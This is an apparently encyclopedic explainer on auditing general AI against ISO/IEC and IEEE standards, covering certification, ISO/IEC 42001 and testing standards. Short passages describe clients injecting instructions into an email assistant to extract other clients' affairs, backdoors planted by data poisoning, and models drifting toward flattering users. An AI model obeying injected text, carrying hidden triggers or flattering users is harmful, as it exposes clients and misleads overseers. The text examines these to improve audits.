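# Continuous auditing of general AI against IEEE and ISO standards

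## Audits, standards and AI systems that keep changing

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against criteria set in advance. The criteria can come from a law, a contract, a company's own policy or a technical standard, which is a published document of agreed definitions, requirements or methods. The main international publishers of these standards are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE).

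Auditing developed for things that change little during the audit, such as a company's accounts for a closed year. But developers alter AI assistants while people are using them, and the most capable assistants have no single job to check them against. In a question they put to AI experts in 2023, researchers assumed that audits of artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have to be continuous. What such an audit could measure depends partly on the AI and partly on what standards, audits and certificates are.

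### Standards and the bodies that write them

ISO's *Consumers and Standards* describes a standard as a document that gives guidance on the design, use or performance of things, agreed by experts through consensus and approved by a recognised body. *Standards at a glance*, from the AI Standards Hub, adds that standards are voluntary. NIST (2026), the American government's standards and measurement agency, also supports a voluntary, industry-led approach to international standards. A law or contract can still make a standard mandatory for a particular company.

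ISO/IEC's *Standardization and related activities — General vocabulary* (2004) notes that the English word "standard" has two meanings, for which French has separate words. A *norme* is a document of agreed rules, while an *étalon* is a reference for measurement, such as a calibrated weight. Below, "standard" always means a *norme*. The distinction matters for AI because a committee can write a rule that requires a company to measure its model's abilities before anyone has developed a reliable reference for measuring them.

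Four kinds of standard come up in AI audits. For a kettle, for example, a vocabulary standard would define "boil-dry protection". A test-method standard would specify how a laboratory empties the kettle, switches it on and times the cut-out. A product standard would set the longest cut-out time allowed. A management-system standard would require the manufacturer to assign responsibility for safety, keep records and correct faults, but would not set a time limit for the cut-out.

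HZN, Croatia's national standards body, formally defines three of these in *Types of standards*. Its definition of a product standard relies on "fitness for purpose", which will be hard to apply to a product with no particular purpose. It defines a testing standard as one that covers test methods, sometimes with rules for sampling, statistics and the order of tests. The fourth kind covers management systems. Dansk Standard explains in *What is a management system* that these streamline the steps an organisation repeats to meet its objectives, whether for product quality, the environment or safety at work.

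Most of these exist for AI. ISO/IEC 42001 is the management-system standard, and ISO/IEC 22989 defines the vocabulary. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) adapts an existing series on software testing to AI systems. For product requirements, the AI Standards Hub gives the example of how accurate a device must be to count as safe enough for healthcare. A general assistant has no obvious equivalent. NIST observes that developing a formal standard typically requires foundational technical work first, and much of the doubt about general AI is whether that work exists yet.

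ISO is a federation of national standards bodies, one per country, which send experts to its technical committees. IEC does the same job for electrical and electronic technology. The two share a committee for information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee SC 42 writes their AI standards. The IEEE Standards Association is the standards-writing arm of a professional society of engineers, and individuals and companies take part in it directly rather than through national delegations. The three also publish some standards jointly, including the software-testing series that SC 42 adapted and the system life cycle standard from which it took its definition of "life cycle".

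### Who audits, and who vouches for the auditor

*Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles* (ISO/IEC 17000:2020) defines an audit as a process of obtaining relevant information about an object and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the object fulfils specified requirements. It adds that the requirements must exist before the audit starts so that the auditor knows what information to collect. The object can be a product, process, service, person, set of data or claim, so a reader told that a company "passed an audit" still needs to find out which of these the auditor examined.

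In testing, which is narrower than auditing, somebody follows a procedure to determine a characteristic of the object. A test result becomes part of an audit when an auditor compares it with a requirement. The same is true of monitoring data, which is collected from a running system.

Audits also differ by who carries them out:

- In a first-party audit the organisation checks itself. Hiring a consultant doesn't change that, so long as the consultant acts on the organisation's behalf and under its control.
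- In a second-party audit the checker has a user's interest in the result, as when a bank examines the supplier of its AI software.
- In a third-party audit the checker is independent of the provider and has no user interest either.

Government bodies fit these categories badly. ISO/IEC 17000 lists regulators who protect consumers among the second parties, because they represent users. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) puts statutory and regulatory audits in the third-party column of its table of audit types. A state institute that tests AI models could therefore claim either label, and a statute that simply requires "third-party audits" would leave it unclear whether the institute's tests qualify.

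Certification is a third party's written statement that an object fulfils specified requirements. When a company issues such a statement about its own product, it is called a declaration. ISO/IEC 17000 notes that neither is a legal guarantee. ISO does not certify anyone, so the phrase "certified by ISO" is always wrong. Separate certification bodies issue certifications, usually for a fee from the company they examine.

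An accreditation body, generally a national one, checks whether a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in a specific activity. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated sits above the national bodies and has taken over the roles of two older international associations. Accreditation is optional, and ISO warns against assuming that a certifier without it is disreputable. An accredited certifier has shown that it can apply a given standard properly, but if the standard requires the wrong measurements, the certifier will still make them.

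People use the word "audit" in different senses. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, traces it to the Latin for a hearing, and dates modern financial auditing to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts. Social scientists, however, use "audit study" for a kind of field experiment. In one well-known case, researchers answered job advertisements with similar fictitious résumés under white-sounding and black-sounding names, then counted the callbacks. Many early "algorithm audits" follow this second tradition, in which outsiders probe a system without its owner's help. These audits can reveal a great deal, but nobody has agreed in advance what result would count as a pass.

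Mökander also distinguishes technology-oriented audits, which examine what an AI system can do and how it behaves, from process-oriented audits, which examine how its provider manages quality and risk. He argues that a workable procedure needs elements of both, and complains that researchers working on one kind seldom talk to those working on the other. Citing safety audits in industry, he also warns that audits can become box-ticking exercises and create a false sense of security, which may leave people worse off than no audit would.

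### General AI, continual learning and autonomy

The shared vocabulary for AI is ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology* (2022), which SC 42 prepared. The European standards organisations adopted the text unchanged, and their rules require the national standards bodies of 34 countries to adopt it too.

SC 42 defines general AI as a type of AI system that "addresses a broad range of tasks with a satisfactory level of performance". Narrow AI, by contrast, focuses on defined tasks to address a specific problem. SC 42 adds in a note that people often use the term AGI in a stronger sense, for systems that can perform all the tasks a human can.

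The definition does not give an auditor a pass mark, even when each of its terms is looked up. A task is an action required to achieve a specific goal, and the action may be physical or cognitive. Performance is a "measurable result", which may be quantitative or qualitative. These definitions leave open how many tasks make a range broad, which tasks belong in it, what level is satisfactory and who has to be satisfied. One auditor could test an assistant on office work and find it satisfactory, while another could include nursing and plumbing and find it unsatisfactory, and both would be using the definition correctly. This is not a fault in a vocabulary, which is meant to help people communicate, but the missing numbers have to come from some other standard. The problem is much smaller with narrow AI because the defined task already indicates what to test, such as whether a system that reads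 chest X-rays reads them correctly.

The stronger definition at least gives auditors a human to compare the system with, but no finite set of tests could confirm that a system meets it. A single task that some person can do and the system cannot would refute the claim. The note also leaves open whether the human is an expert or a beginner. By the weaker definition, the leading AI assistants of 2026 arguably count as general AI already.

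SC 42 also defines continual learning more narrowly than everyday usage does, as incremental training during the operation phase of a system's life. A developer who trains a new version in the laboratory and releases it every month is not doing continual learning in this sense.

ISO/IEC defines autonomy as the ability of a system to modify its intended domain of use, or its goal, without external intervention, control or oversight. Most products sold as "autonomous agents" do not meet this definition. They are automated, meaning that they work without human intervention under specified conditions. They are also heteronomous, SC 42's term for a system that operates under external constraint. A truly autonomous system would be hard to certify, because a certificate has a defined scope and the system could move outside it without external intervention. It would also fit poorly with SC 42's definition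 of an AI system, which refers to "a given set of human-defined objectives".

### How a deployed system changes

Learning in operation is only one way an AI system can differ from the one an auditor examined. The table lists eight. An "outsider" here is someone with an ordinary customer's access, and a "deployer" is a business that builds its own product on a developer's model.

| What changes | Who controls it | What an outsider can see |
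|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers that training produces | The developer | A new version name, if the developer announces one; the weights themselves only if the developer publishes them |
| System prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's words | The developer or the deployer | Usually nothing, unless the company publishes the text |
| Tools and permissions, such as web access or the right to send email | The developer and deployer, and often the user who connects an account | Most new features; seldom the exact limits |
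| Safety filters, separate checks on inputs and outputs | The developer or the deployer | Refusals, without the rule behind them |
| Serving hardware and software, which run the model | The developer or a cloud company | Very little beyond speed and breakdowns |
| Memory and connected data | The developer or deployer designs it; use fills it | A user's own saved material, at most |
| Learning in operation | The developer decides whether it happens; incoming data shape the result | Nothing directly |
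| Users and their inputs | Nobody fully | Only the outsider's own use |

SC 42 has begun to address some of these changes. In a draft amendment on generative AI, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), the committee notes that a prompt can be fixed or editable. It also describes retrieval-augmented generation, which feeds a language model new text from files or a database without retraining it. Such a system's answers can change when somebody edits a document. The draft does not change the definition of general AI. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* also covers retraining, continuous validation and model drift. Drift is a change over time in a system's behaviour or inputs after somebody has assessed it.

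The developer or deployer decides on the weights, the system prompt, the filters and usually the serving software, so it could promise to report every change to them. Outsiders are least able to detect these changes. They can only run the same tests repeatedly and notice when the answers shift, and even then they have to guess what changed. The developer may also hold records of what users type, but it cannot promise that they will keep typing the same sort of thing. An auditor therefore needs the company's help, and Mökander expects intellectual property and privacy law to restrict how much of that help auditors get.

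### Certified in January, altered in March

Suppose a company sells an assistant that reads a firm's incoming email and drafts replies. In January an independent body tests it against a product standard that requires, among other things, that the assistant not reveal one client's affairs to another. A member of staff reads each draft before it goes out. The assistant passes, and the company puts the certificate on its website.

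In March the company lets the assistant send replies by itself. It also shortens the system prompt, which removes an instruction to ask a person in doubtful cases. The weights and the product's name are the same as in January. The January tests were sound, but they covered a setup in which the assistant's replies went through a person before reaching the client.

Under a periodic audit, the certifier returns the following January. A good auditor will probably find the change in the company's records and test the new arrangement. By then, though, customers will have relied for most of a year on an audit of a system that no longer exists, and the certificate will have been valid when any letter went to the wrong client.

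In a continuous audit, the January certificate would list its validity conditions, the facts that must stay true for the audit's conclusion to hold: this model version, this system prompt, and permission to draft but not to send. The March update breaks two of these conditions. The company would notify the certifier, or the certifier's software would detect the change, and an auditor would repeat the tests that the change could affect. The certifier would then keep, suspend or withdraw the certificate. The vocabulary in ISO/IEC 17000 already allows for this. It defines surveillance as the systematic repetition of checks to keep a statement of conformity valid, without setting an interval, and it allows a suspension to cover only part of a certificate's scope.

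The company may have been logging every email all along, which is monitoring. But the logs don't protect anyone until someone checks them against the requirement about clients' affairs.

A list of validity conditions would not catch everything either. Suppose that in May some clients realize that no person reads their messages first, and they start writing instructions to the assistant, asking what other clients have been told. The company has changed nothing since March, so an auditor would learn of the problem only from samples of the assistant's correspondence. A continuous audit therefore needs ongoing samples as well as notices of change.

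All of this assumes that the January certificate covered the assistant. If it covered the company's management system, the March update might not have affected it, provided the company reviewed and recorded the change as its own procedures require.

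## What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO/IEC, 2023), the management-system standard for AI, is written for organisations of any size that provide or use AI-based products or services. A dental practice with a booking chatbot can apply it, as can a company that trains the most capable models. Like other management-system standards, it governs how the organisation works and sets no limit on how often a model may err.

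### From scope to correction

Suppose the company with the email assistant decides to apply the standard. It first has to determine what its AI systems are for and what its role is. It may be a producer (which designs, develops, tests and deploys AI products), a provider (which offers them to others), a user, or more than one of these. It also sets the boundary of the management system, called the scope, which may be limited to part of the business. *Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis* (2025), from the British certifier ISOQAR, includes a sample scope statement for a single cloud service that sales and marketing managers use to check and report their data. A genuine certificate with that scope would cover none of the company's other work with AI.

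Senior management then adopts an AI policy. According to ISOQAR's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Gap Analysis* (2025), the policy should fit the organisation's business strategy, values, tolerance for risk and legal duties. The company uses the policy to set its objectives, such as keeping one client's information out of replies to another.

Two assessments follow. The risk assessment covers uncertainty about whether things will turn out as the company expects. The impact assessment covers what the AI system may do to individuals, groups and societies, and ISOQAR advises including reasonably foreseeable misuse. If the assistant reveals a client's divorce to a stranger, the client's distress belongs in the impact assessment. It also becomes a risk to the company if the client sues. *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* (Tamura, 2025) describes the impact assessment as a precursor to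 the work on risk, although it comes later in the standard's numbering.

In risk treatment, the company chooses controls, measures that keep a risk at its present level or change it. Annex A of the standard is a reference list of controls, and Annex B, about half of the 51-page document, gives guidance on implementing them. The company does not have to adopt the whole list and can add its own controls. It records its choices in a statement of applicability, which lists every necessary control and justifies each inclusion or omission. The statement must also list every risk the company has identified and the measures against it.

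For the email assistant, one such control might be a staff member reading each draft. When the company drops that check in March, its statement of applicability becomes out of date. The standard allows the change, but the company has to reconsider the risk and either name another control or explain why it needs none.

The company then runs the system and keeps records. Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* mentions competence records, monitoring records and event logs among the documents to expect. The company audits itself at intervals, and senior management reviews the results. The standard distinguishes between repairing the damage when something goes wrong and taking corrective action, which removes the cause so that the fault does not recur. If a letter reaches the wrong client, an apology repairs some of the damage. Corrective action would mean finding out why the assistant chose that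 address and changing whatever allowed it.

### What the company measures, and against what

The International Association of Privacy Professionals' *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* notes that an organisation must monitor and measure the performance of its management system but can decide what to monitor and measure. Much of the standard leaves similar choices to the organisation.

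| Subject | What the company has to do | What it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Set objectives consistent with its AI policy and plan how to achieve them | The objectives, including any target figure |
| Risk | Assess and treat its AI risks, and document the results | How much risk it will tolerate |
| Impact | Identify, evaluate and address effects on people and societies | The threshold at which it acts |
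| Controls | Justify each inclusion and exclusion | Which controls its risks call for |
| Monitoring | Monitor and measure how the management system performs | What to measure |

Even some definitions depend on the company's own choices. ISO/IEC defines data quality as data meeting "the organization's data requirements for a specific context", and effectiveness as the extent to which the company carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. Effectiveness in this sense is easier to achieve with an unambitious plan.

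Two companies that sell email assistants could both hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and a customer comparing the certificates would see no difference, even if one product misdirected replies fifty times as often as the other. Suppose the first company aims for no more than one misdirected reply in 10,000, finds that it is getting one in 5,000, and opens a corrective action. The second aims for one in 100 and achieves exactly that. Only the second company has met its objective, despite its higher error rate.

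A certifier must check that the client's risk assessment adequately reflects its activities and that the client has identified the controls it needs. An auditor might well challenge a target of one in 100 for confidential letters, but would have to argue from the company's own risk assessment or from the law, because the standard sets no figure. A single figure could hardly suit both a spam filter and a medical assistant. ISO/IEC explains in the introduction that the standard avoids specific guidance on management processes and leaves organisations to combine it with other standards and their own experience.

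### How a certifier works

Certifiers follow two sets of rules. ISO/IEC 17021-1 (2015) governs the certification of all management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), adds rules for AI management systems. The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) from NABCB, an Indian accreditation body, sets out both in a checklist that certifiers complete when they apply for accreditation.

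Several of the rules protect the certifier's independence. The certifier may not advise a client on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or do the client's internal audits. Its auditors can point out a fault but may not recommend a specific solution. The people who decide whether to grant the certificate must not be those who carried out the audit.

An auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent training, four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, and 24 hours of relevant audit training. The auditor must also have taken part in at least three management-system audits or spent ten days auditing. During a transition period that ends by the close of 2027 at the latest, team leaders can count experience of information-security audits in place of ISO/IEC 42001 audits.

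One year of AI-related work is not much preparation for questioning the research staff of a leading developer. The rules partly make up for this by requiring the team as a whole to understand the technology in scope, and the team can bring in technical experts. When there are signs of serious harm to people, the team must also be able to identify the part of the management system that failed. The listed skills do not include designing or running tests on a model.

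Before the audit, the certifier asks the client whether there is anything it cannot show, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier concludes that it cannot do an adequate audit without that material, the audit cannot go ahead until the client arranges access. This rule limits what a developer can withhold and still be certified, but the certifier decides what is adequate and is paid by the client.

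The length of the audit depends mainly on how many people under the organisation's control take part in the AI life cycle, from design to retirement. NABCB's *Accreditation Criteria For Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)* (2026) requires certifiers to calculate it according to the client's role as well. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* gives these figures, in auditor days, and attributes them to ISO/IEC 42006:

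| People in AI roles | Producer | Developer, provider or user | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 11–15 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 16–25 | 7 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 46–65 | 10 | 7 | 13 |
| 66–85 | 11 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 86–125 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 17.5 |

Contractors count toward the headcount, and part-time work counts in proportion. The starting number of auditor days does not depend on how many models the company releases, how often it changes them or how many people use them. For a team of 40 with several roles, it is 11.5 days. The certifier can adjust the total, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires it to consider the client's complexity and the risks of its products.

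The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, which Tamura puts at one or two days, auditors read the documents and judge whether the system's design meets the standard. Stage 2 usually follows 4 to 12 weeks later and lasts from three days to nine or more. Auditors then check whether the system works in practice and whether the client "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". They collect evidence by interviewing people, watching them work and reading records. The rules allow other methods, so an auditor could try out the model but is not required to.

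A nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement. Before issuing a certificate, the certifier must verify that the client has corrected any major nonconformities. For minor ones, the certifier only needs to accept the client's plan to correct them. Every audit report must include a disclaimer that the audit relied on samples of the available information.

The certificate then runs for three years. In the first and second years the certifier returns for a surveillance audit, which takes about a third as long as the initial audit. In the third year, a recertification audit covers the whole system again. Between these visits the certifier can carry out a special audit, at short notice or unannounced, to investigate a complaint, respond to a change or follow up on a suspended client. The client must also tell the certifier "without delay" about anything that may affect whether its management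 system still meets the standard. The examples given include a new owner, new key staff, a wider scope and major changes to processes, but not a new model.

### Twelve updates and one surveillance audit

Suppose a developer with 150 people in AI roles trains a general assistant, sells it and uses it internally. Its first audit takes 17.5 auditor days by Sensiba's figures. It receives its certificate in mid-January and releases an updated model on the first of every month. It follows the same release procedure each time, so the management system has not changed and the developer has no obvious duty to notify the certifier.

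By the surveillance audit early the following January, the developer has released twelve updates. The auditors have about six auditor days, or three working days for a team of two. They must review internal audits and management reviews, earlier nonconformities, complaints, progress towards objectives, planned improvements, day-to-day control, changes, and the company's use of the certification mark. They cannot examine all twelve releases in depth, so suppose they choose three.

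The auditors ask for the file on each of the three updates. They check who proposed the update, whether anyone reconsidered the risks and impacts, which tests the developer ran, how the results compared with the developer's own thresholds, and who approved the release. The April file has no impact assessment because the team was in a hurry. The missing assessment is a nonconformity even if the April model behaved well.

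The August file is complete. The new model passed every test in the developer's procedure, and the right person signed it off. The model had also become noticeably more willing to agree with users who were wrong, but the developer had no test for this. The auditors find nothing wrong because the developer did everything it said it would. They might still find the problem in the complaints file if users noticed it and complained.

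Sampling also limits what auditors can find. If one of the twelve files has a serious gap and the auditors choose three at random, they have a 25% chance of finding it. If two files have gaps, the chance of finding at least one is about 45%. A sensible auditor would improve these odds by first reading the full release log, where a missing signature is easy to spot, and then choosing the updates that look riskiest. But no choice of files would have exposed the August problem, because the August file was in order.

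The existing rules allow the certifier to do more. One surveillance audit a year is a minimum, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 also allows requests for documents and "other means of monitoring the certified client's performance" between visits. ISO/IEC 42006 adds that the certifier must adapt its surveillance programme to the risks of the client's AI systems and justify the programme it chooses. A certifier and a developer could therefore agree that the developer will send every monthly release file to an auditor within a week, which would be a continuous audit of the release process. The auditor would have found the April gap in April but would still have passed the August model.

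### Anthropic's certificate

In January 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced accredited certification of its AI management system (Anthropic, 2025). Schellman, the firm Tamura works for, issued the certificate under accreditation from the American body ANAB. Anthropic described itself as one of the first frontier AI labs to obtain this certification.

The announcement calls the certificate independent validation that Anthropic has put in place a comprehensive framework to identify, assess and reduce risks from its AI systems, which is a fair description of what such a certificate can support. It also lists "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the framework's key elements. This could mislead a reader, because a certifier can confirm that a company tests its models as its procedures require without repeating any of the tests.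 "Rigorous" is Anthropic's own word, and ISO/IEC 42001 has no scale of rigour.

Anthropic lists the certificate in a support article about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API, and directs readers elsewhere for consumer products such as Claude Free, Pro and Max. This suggests that the certificate covers the commercial products, but the definitive scope is the one printed on the certificate, which Anthropic makes available through its Trust Center. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, anyone can also ask a certifier for the scope and status of a client's certificate, and the certifier must normally answer. The audit report is confidential unless the client agrees to release it.

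Schellman certified Anthropic about six months before ISO/IEC 42006 came out, so the first audit could not have followed the published version. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* now lists ISO/IEC 42006 among its documents for certifiers, and later audits should meet it. If Anthropic passes them, the certificate remains valid until about January 2028, whatever models the company releases in the meantime.

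### A process certificate read as a product certificate

People may mistake the certificate for a finding about the model, and the standards committees evidently expected this. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a company may not put a management-system mark on a product or its packaging, or use it in any way that suggests the product itself has passed. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. If a client makes misleading claims, the certifier must act, which can include withdrawing the certificate or taking legal action.

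Customers can still misread a certificate when companies follow these rules. The buyer of a kettle can find a safety mark on the kettle and a quality certificate for the factory, and seeing both helps the buyer tell them apart. With a general AI assistant, the management certificate may be the only one available. A purchasing officer whose form asks "Is the product certified?" will be tempted to write "Yes, ISO 42001". Mökander's warning about audits that create a false sense of security applies here even if the auditors have done their job well.

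Defenders of the certificate can reply that only processes stay the same long enough to certify. If the certifier had tested the developer's January model, its findings would have been out of date on the first of February, whereas the release procedure might last the full three years. A good procedure also offers some protection against bad future models, which no test of the present model can do.

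This reply shows that a three-year certificate is unsuitable for a model that changes monthly, but it does not rule out a certificate that is valid only for a given model version, with new tests whenever the version changes. Whether that is practical depends on how much the tests cost and how far anyone can trust them. The reply also assumes that a sound process leads to a sound model, which is true only if the developer's tests detect the faults that matter. If they don't, the developer can follow the procedure correctly and still approve bad updates.

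A certificate can provide evidence about a model's behaviour if the company's objectives cover that behaviour. ISO/IEC 42006 requires auditors to determine whether the client has achieved the objectives of its management system. If an objective is "no more than one misdirected reply in 10,000", the auditors have to look for evidence about misdirected replies, but if it is "promote a culture of responsible AI", they don't have to look at the model's output. Because certificates differ in how much they imply about a model, a customer who wants to know should ask for the company's objectives, statement of applicability and results as well as the certificate.

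The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 also describes a way to combine the two kinds of certification. A certifier can make the management-system certificate part of a product certification scheme and rely on it to avoid duplicate testing. The management audit would then cover how the developer releases updates, and product tests would cover the assistant. For a general assistant, somebody would first have to write the product requirements and test methods.

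## ISO, IEC and IEEE standards that measure the AI system itself

SC 42 and IEEE have also written documents about the properties of AI systems rather than the companies that make them. To certify the email assistant as a product, an auditor would need a property to measure, a scale, a pass mark, and a rule for what happens to the result when the developer changes the system. The existing documents name many properties but contain few scales and even fewer pass marks.

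Most of them also cost money, although IEEE gives away its standard on transparency. ISO/IEC (2024) charges 159 Swiss francs for TS 8200, on controlling AI systems. The free previews of the ISO/IEC documents are incomplete. The preview of TR 42106, on benchmarking, contains only the introduction, definitions and bibliography, and the preview of TS 42119-2, on testing, has little beyond a contents list and some definitions. If a laboratory says it tested a product "in line with TS 42119-2", a customer has to buy the document to find out what that involved.

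### A list of qualities

ISO/IEC 25059 is a quality model, a structured list of properties that a good system should have. It extends SQuaRE, an older family of software quality standards. The first edition came out in June 2023. Voting on a draft of the second edition closed in March 2026, and the entry *ISO/IEC 25059* in arc42's online software quality reference lists the text as a final draft.

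The draft in CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025) has more than forty product qualities under nine headings, such as reliability, security and safety. SC 42 took most of them from the list for ordinary software and added six for AI:

- **Functional adaptability:** how accurately the system learns from data or from its own earlier actions, and uses what it learns in later predictions.
- **Robustness:** how far the system stays correct "under any circumstances".
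- **Transparency:** how far appropriate information about the system reaches the people concerned.
- **User controllability:** how far a user can intervene in good time.
- **Intervenability:** how far an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm.
- **Environmental sustainability:** a quality new to the second edition.

SC 42 also changed the note on functional correctness (giving correct results with the needed precision) to warn that AI systems do not usually achieve this in all observed circumstances.

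Another list covers quality in use, including how far a system reduces societal and ethical risks. SC 42's note to that quality covers fairness, privacy, accountability, respect for the rule of law and labour practices, among other things, so a single score for it would mean very little.

Nearly all these definitions begin with "degree to which", but they have no units. Other SQuaRE standards supply measures for ordinary software, but there are none for the new AI qualities. ISO/IEC acknowledged this gap in a proposal for a document that would fill it, and said the gap makes numerical evaluation of these qualities "challenging". It also argued that the technical content is stable and well understood enough for a full international standard. That seems optimistic when the committee has yet to supply the measures, though it is more plausible for a system that sorts photographs than for a general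 assistant. ISO/IEC has since approved the project, and a working group has prepared a draft.

### Correctness and robustness need a task

Until that project is finished, developers can use the guidance in TS 25058, which ISO/IEC (2024) published in January 2024. ISO/IEC left out exact measurements and thresholds because these vary with the nature of each system.

To assess correctness, SC 42 advises developers to choose a measure that suits the type of problem and the stakeholders' aims, then test the system on representative data it was not trained on. Suggested methods include having a panel of experts review the results, comparing the system with the one it replaces, and running field trials. In metamorphic testing, the tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. For example, slightly brightening a chest X-ray should not change the diagnosis.

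This guidance works well for a system with a single task, such as reading X-rays. An auditor could apply it to a general assistant one task at a time, but the guidance on correctness has no rule for combining the results. Even good results on forty tasks would show little about how the assistant performs on a task that wasn't tested.

Robustness has a similar problem. The definition in ISO/IEC 25059 covers any circumstances, which nobody can test. TS 25058 narrows the task by having developers measure robustness within a "bounded domain", which has clearly defined attributes and training data representative of what the system will meet. They should then add rare and abnormal events and look for the points where the system fails. A bounded domain for the X-ray system might be adult patients and three makes of scanner. For a general assistant, the domain would be whatever a person might type,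 in any language, with any file attached, so it has almost no bounds. The developer could restrict the claim to business letters in English, but then the certificate would have to carry the same restriction.

The guidance is more helpful on change after release. ISO/IEC tells developers to keep evaluating correctness on production data, meaning the inputs that the system receives in real use. It also advises that an AI system should have a way to adapt to changes in those inputs, through continuous learning or automated retraining. The organisation repeatedly monitors the system and its surroundings, analyses whether to adapt, plans the change and carries it out. A developer who follows this advice will keep making the kind of change that puts an audit out of date. The clause on adaptability calls for new functional tests on new data, but it doesn't specify how large a change must be before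 the developer repeats the whole evaluation.

In the draft second edition of ISO/IEC 25059, SC 42 warns that more adaptability isn't always better either, because high adaptability can make unhelpful outcomes more likely. For instance, an assistant that adapts to its users' approval might learn to flatter them. An auditor would therefore have to measure how the adaptation affects correctness and the other qualities.

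### Test methods without numbers

The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers testing. Part 2, published in November 2025, takes a risk-based approach, in which the tester works out what could go wrong and chooses tests accordingly. The final draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) has separate types of test for data quality and for AI models. It also defines concept drift, which involves a change in the statistical properties of input data.

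It also has special measures of test coverage, which is how much of a system the tests have exercised. In ordinary software, testers can count the lines of code that ran. That number is nearly useless for a language model, because the program around the weights is short and a single prompt runs most of it. Other kinds of coverage, such as of parts of the network or types of input, are more informative, but even high coverage doesn't show that the answers were right.

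Part 3 covers verification and validation. Verification checks that the developer built the system as specified, and validation checks that it suits its purpose. The draft (ISO/IEC, 2026) includes formal methods (mathematical proofs about a system), simulation and evaluation. According to MLCommons, an engineering consortium that develops AI benchmarks, Parts 2 and 3 both cite its benchmarks, including MLPerf for computing performance and AILuminate for safety, as examples of standardised testing. Citing a benchmark as an example doesn't make it mandatory to use it or to reach a given score on it.

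Parts 7 and 8 are still in preparation and come closer to how developers test general assistants today. Part 7 covers red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. ISO/IEC plans for it to apply to any kind of AI technology and to give guidance on risks, routes of attack, and how to plan and carry out the exercise. Part 8 combines red teaming with benchmarking for generative systems that take text and return text, such as chatbots and code generators. The proposal limits its red teaming to attacks made through prompts and leaves out data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. Testers who only write prompts would probably miss a hidden behaviour planted that way, unless they happened to type the phrase that triggers it. The scope covers what an assistant writes but doesn't mention the tools it acts with, such as a connected email account.

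SC 42 decided in advance to keep Part 8 qualitative. It will describe the concerns an assessment should cover but will not set quantities such as a minimum number of prompts. If an assistant gives a dangerous answer to one in every 1,000 prompts of a certain kind, a laboratory that tries 100 such prompts at random has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer, while a laboratory that tries 5,000 has a more than 99% chance. Both laboratories could follow Part 8 correctly, even though the first would usually report finding no dangerous answers.

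There is a reasonable case for leaving the number out, because a hundred prompts from a skilled attacker may find more failures than 5,000 from a bored one, and a fixed minimum would encourage laboratories to pad their tests with extra prompts. But SC 42 could still require laboratories to report how many prompts they used and how rare a failure they could have detected, so that readers could at least see how the two laboratories' tests differed.

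MLCommons is also helping to draft ISO/IEC 42003, which will give guidance on applying ISO/IEC 42001. It wants benchmarking to continue after deployment. That would supply regular data for a continuous audit, but not the thresholds for judging it. MLCommons stands to benefit from more benchmarking, and it acknowledges that developers have to work out how to keep benchmarks relevant as AI improves.

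### Grading tests by complexity and use

Thresholds for very different systems can vary with what is at stake. ISO/IEC TR 42106, a technical report published in July 2026, examines this approach. It defines a benchmark as a reference point for comparison, whereas AI researchers usually use the word for a set of test questions.

SC 42 illustrates the idea with two systems that estimate people's disposable income. A company uses a simple statistical formula to choose which advertisements people see. A bank uses a large neural network to decide who gets a housing loan. The bank's system is harder to understand and can do more damage, so it should have to meet stricter target values. The report reviews existing frameworks for grading AI systems this way and identifies gaps in them.

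Its three case examples are a system that recommends training to employees, one that recognises what a user wants, and one that generates clinical pathways, which are plans for medical care. Each has a defined use to grade, but a general assistant might do all three jobs. The certifier could apply the strictest grade to everything, which would hold even low-risk requests, such as writing a poem, to medical standards, or it could grade each use separately. With separate grades, the right grade could change without any action by the developer, for example when a bank employee started asking the assistant about loan applications. The certificate would then have to specify the permitted uses as conditions of its validity, and someone would have to watch for new uses.

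TR 42106 also has clauses on complex adaptive systems and on the limits of benchmarking. A "complex adaptive system" usually means a set of parts that keep adjusting to one another, which makes the whole hard to predict from tests of the parts. An assistant and its users are such a system if people learn which requests work and the developer retrains the model on what they typed. The report's bibliography lists research on how benchmark results can mislead when test data is reused or differs from real use. The report's stated aim, though, is to examine whether graded benchmarking is feasible. As of July 2026, SC 42 had not yet proposed grades for general AI.

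### Stopping a system and taking over

Some properties depend much less on the task. A pause button on the email assistant ought to work whether the assistant is writing to a client or summarising a contract. TS 8200, which ISO/IEC (2024) published in April 2024, covers this kind of control. Under it, a system is controllable if it meets two conditions:

1. The system can show its state to a controller, who may be an authorised person or another external agent, well enough for the controller to control it.
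2. The system can accept and carry out the controller's instructions, which then change its state.

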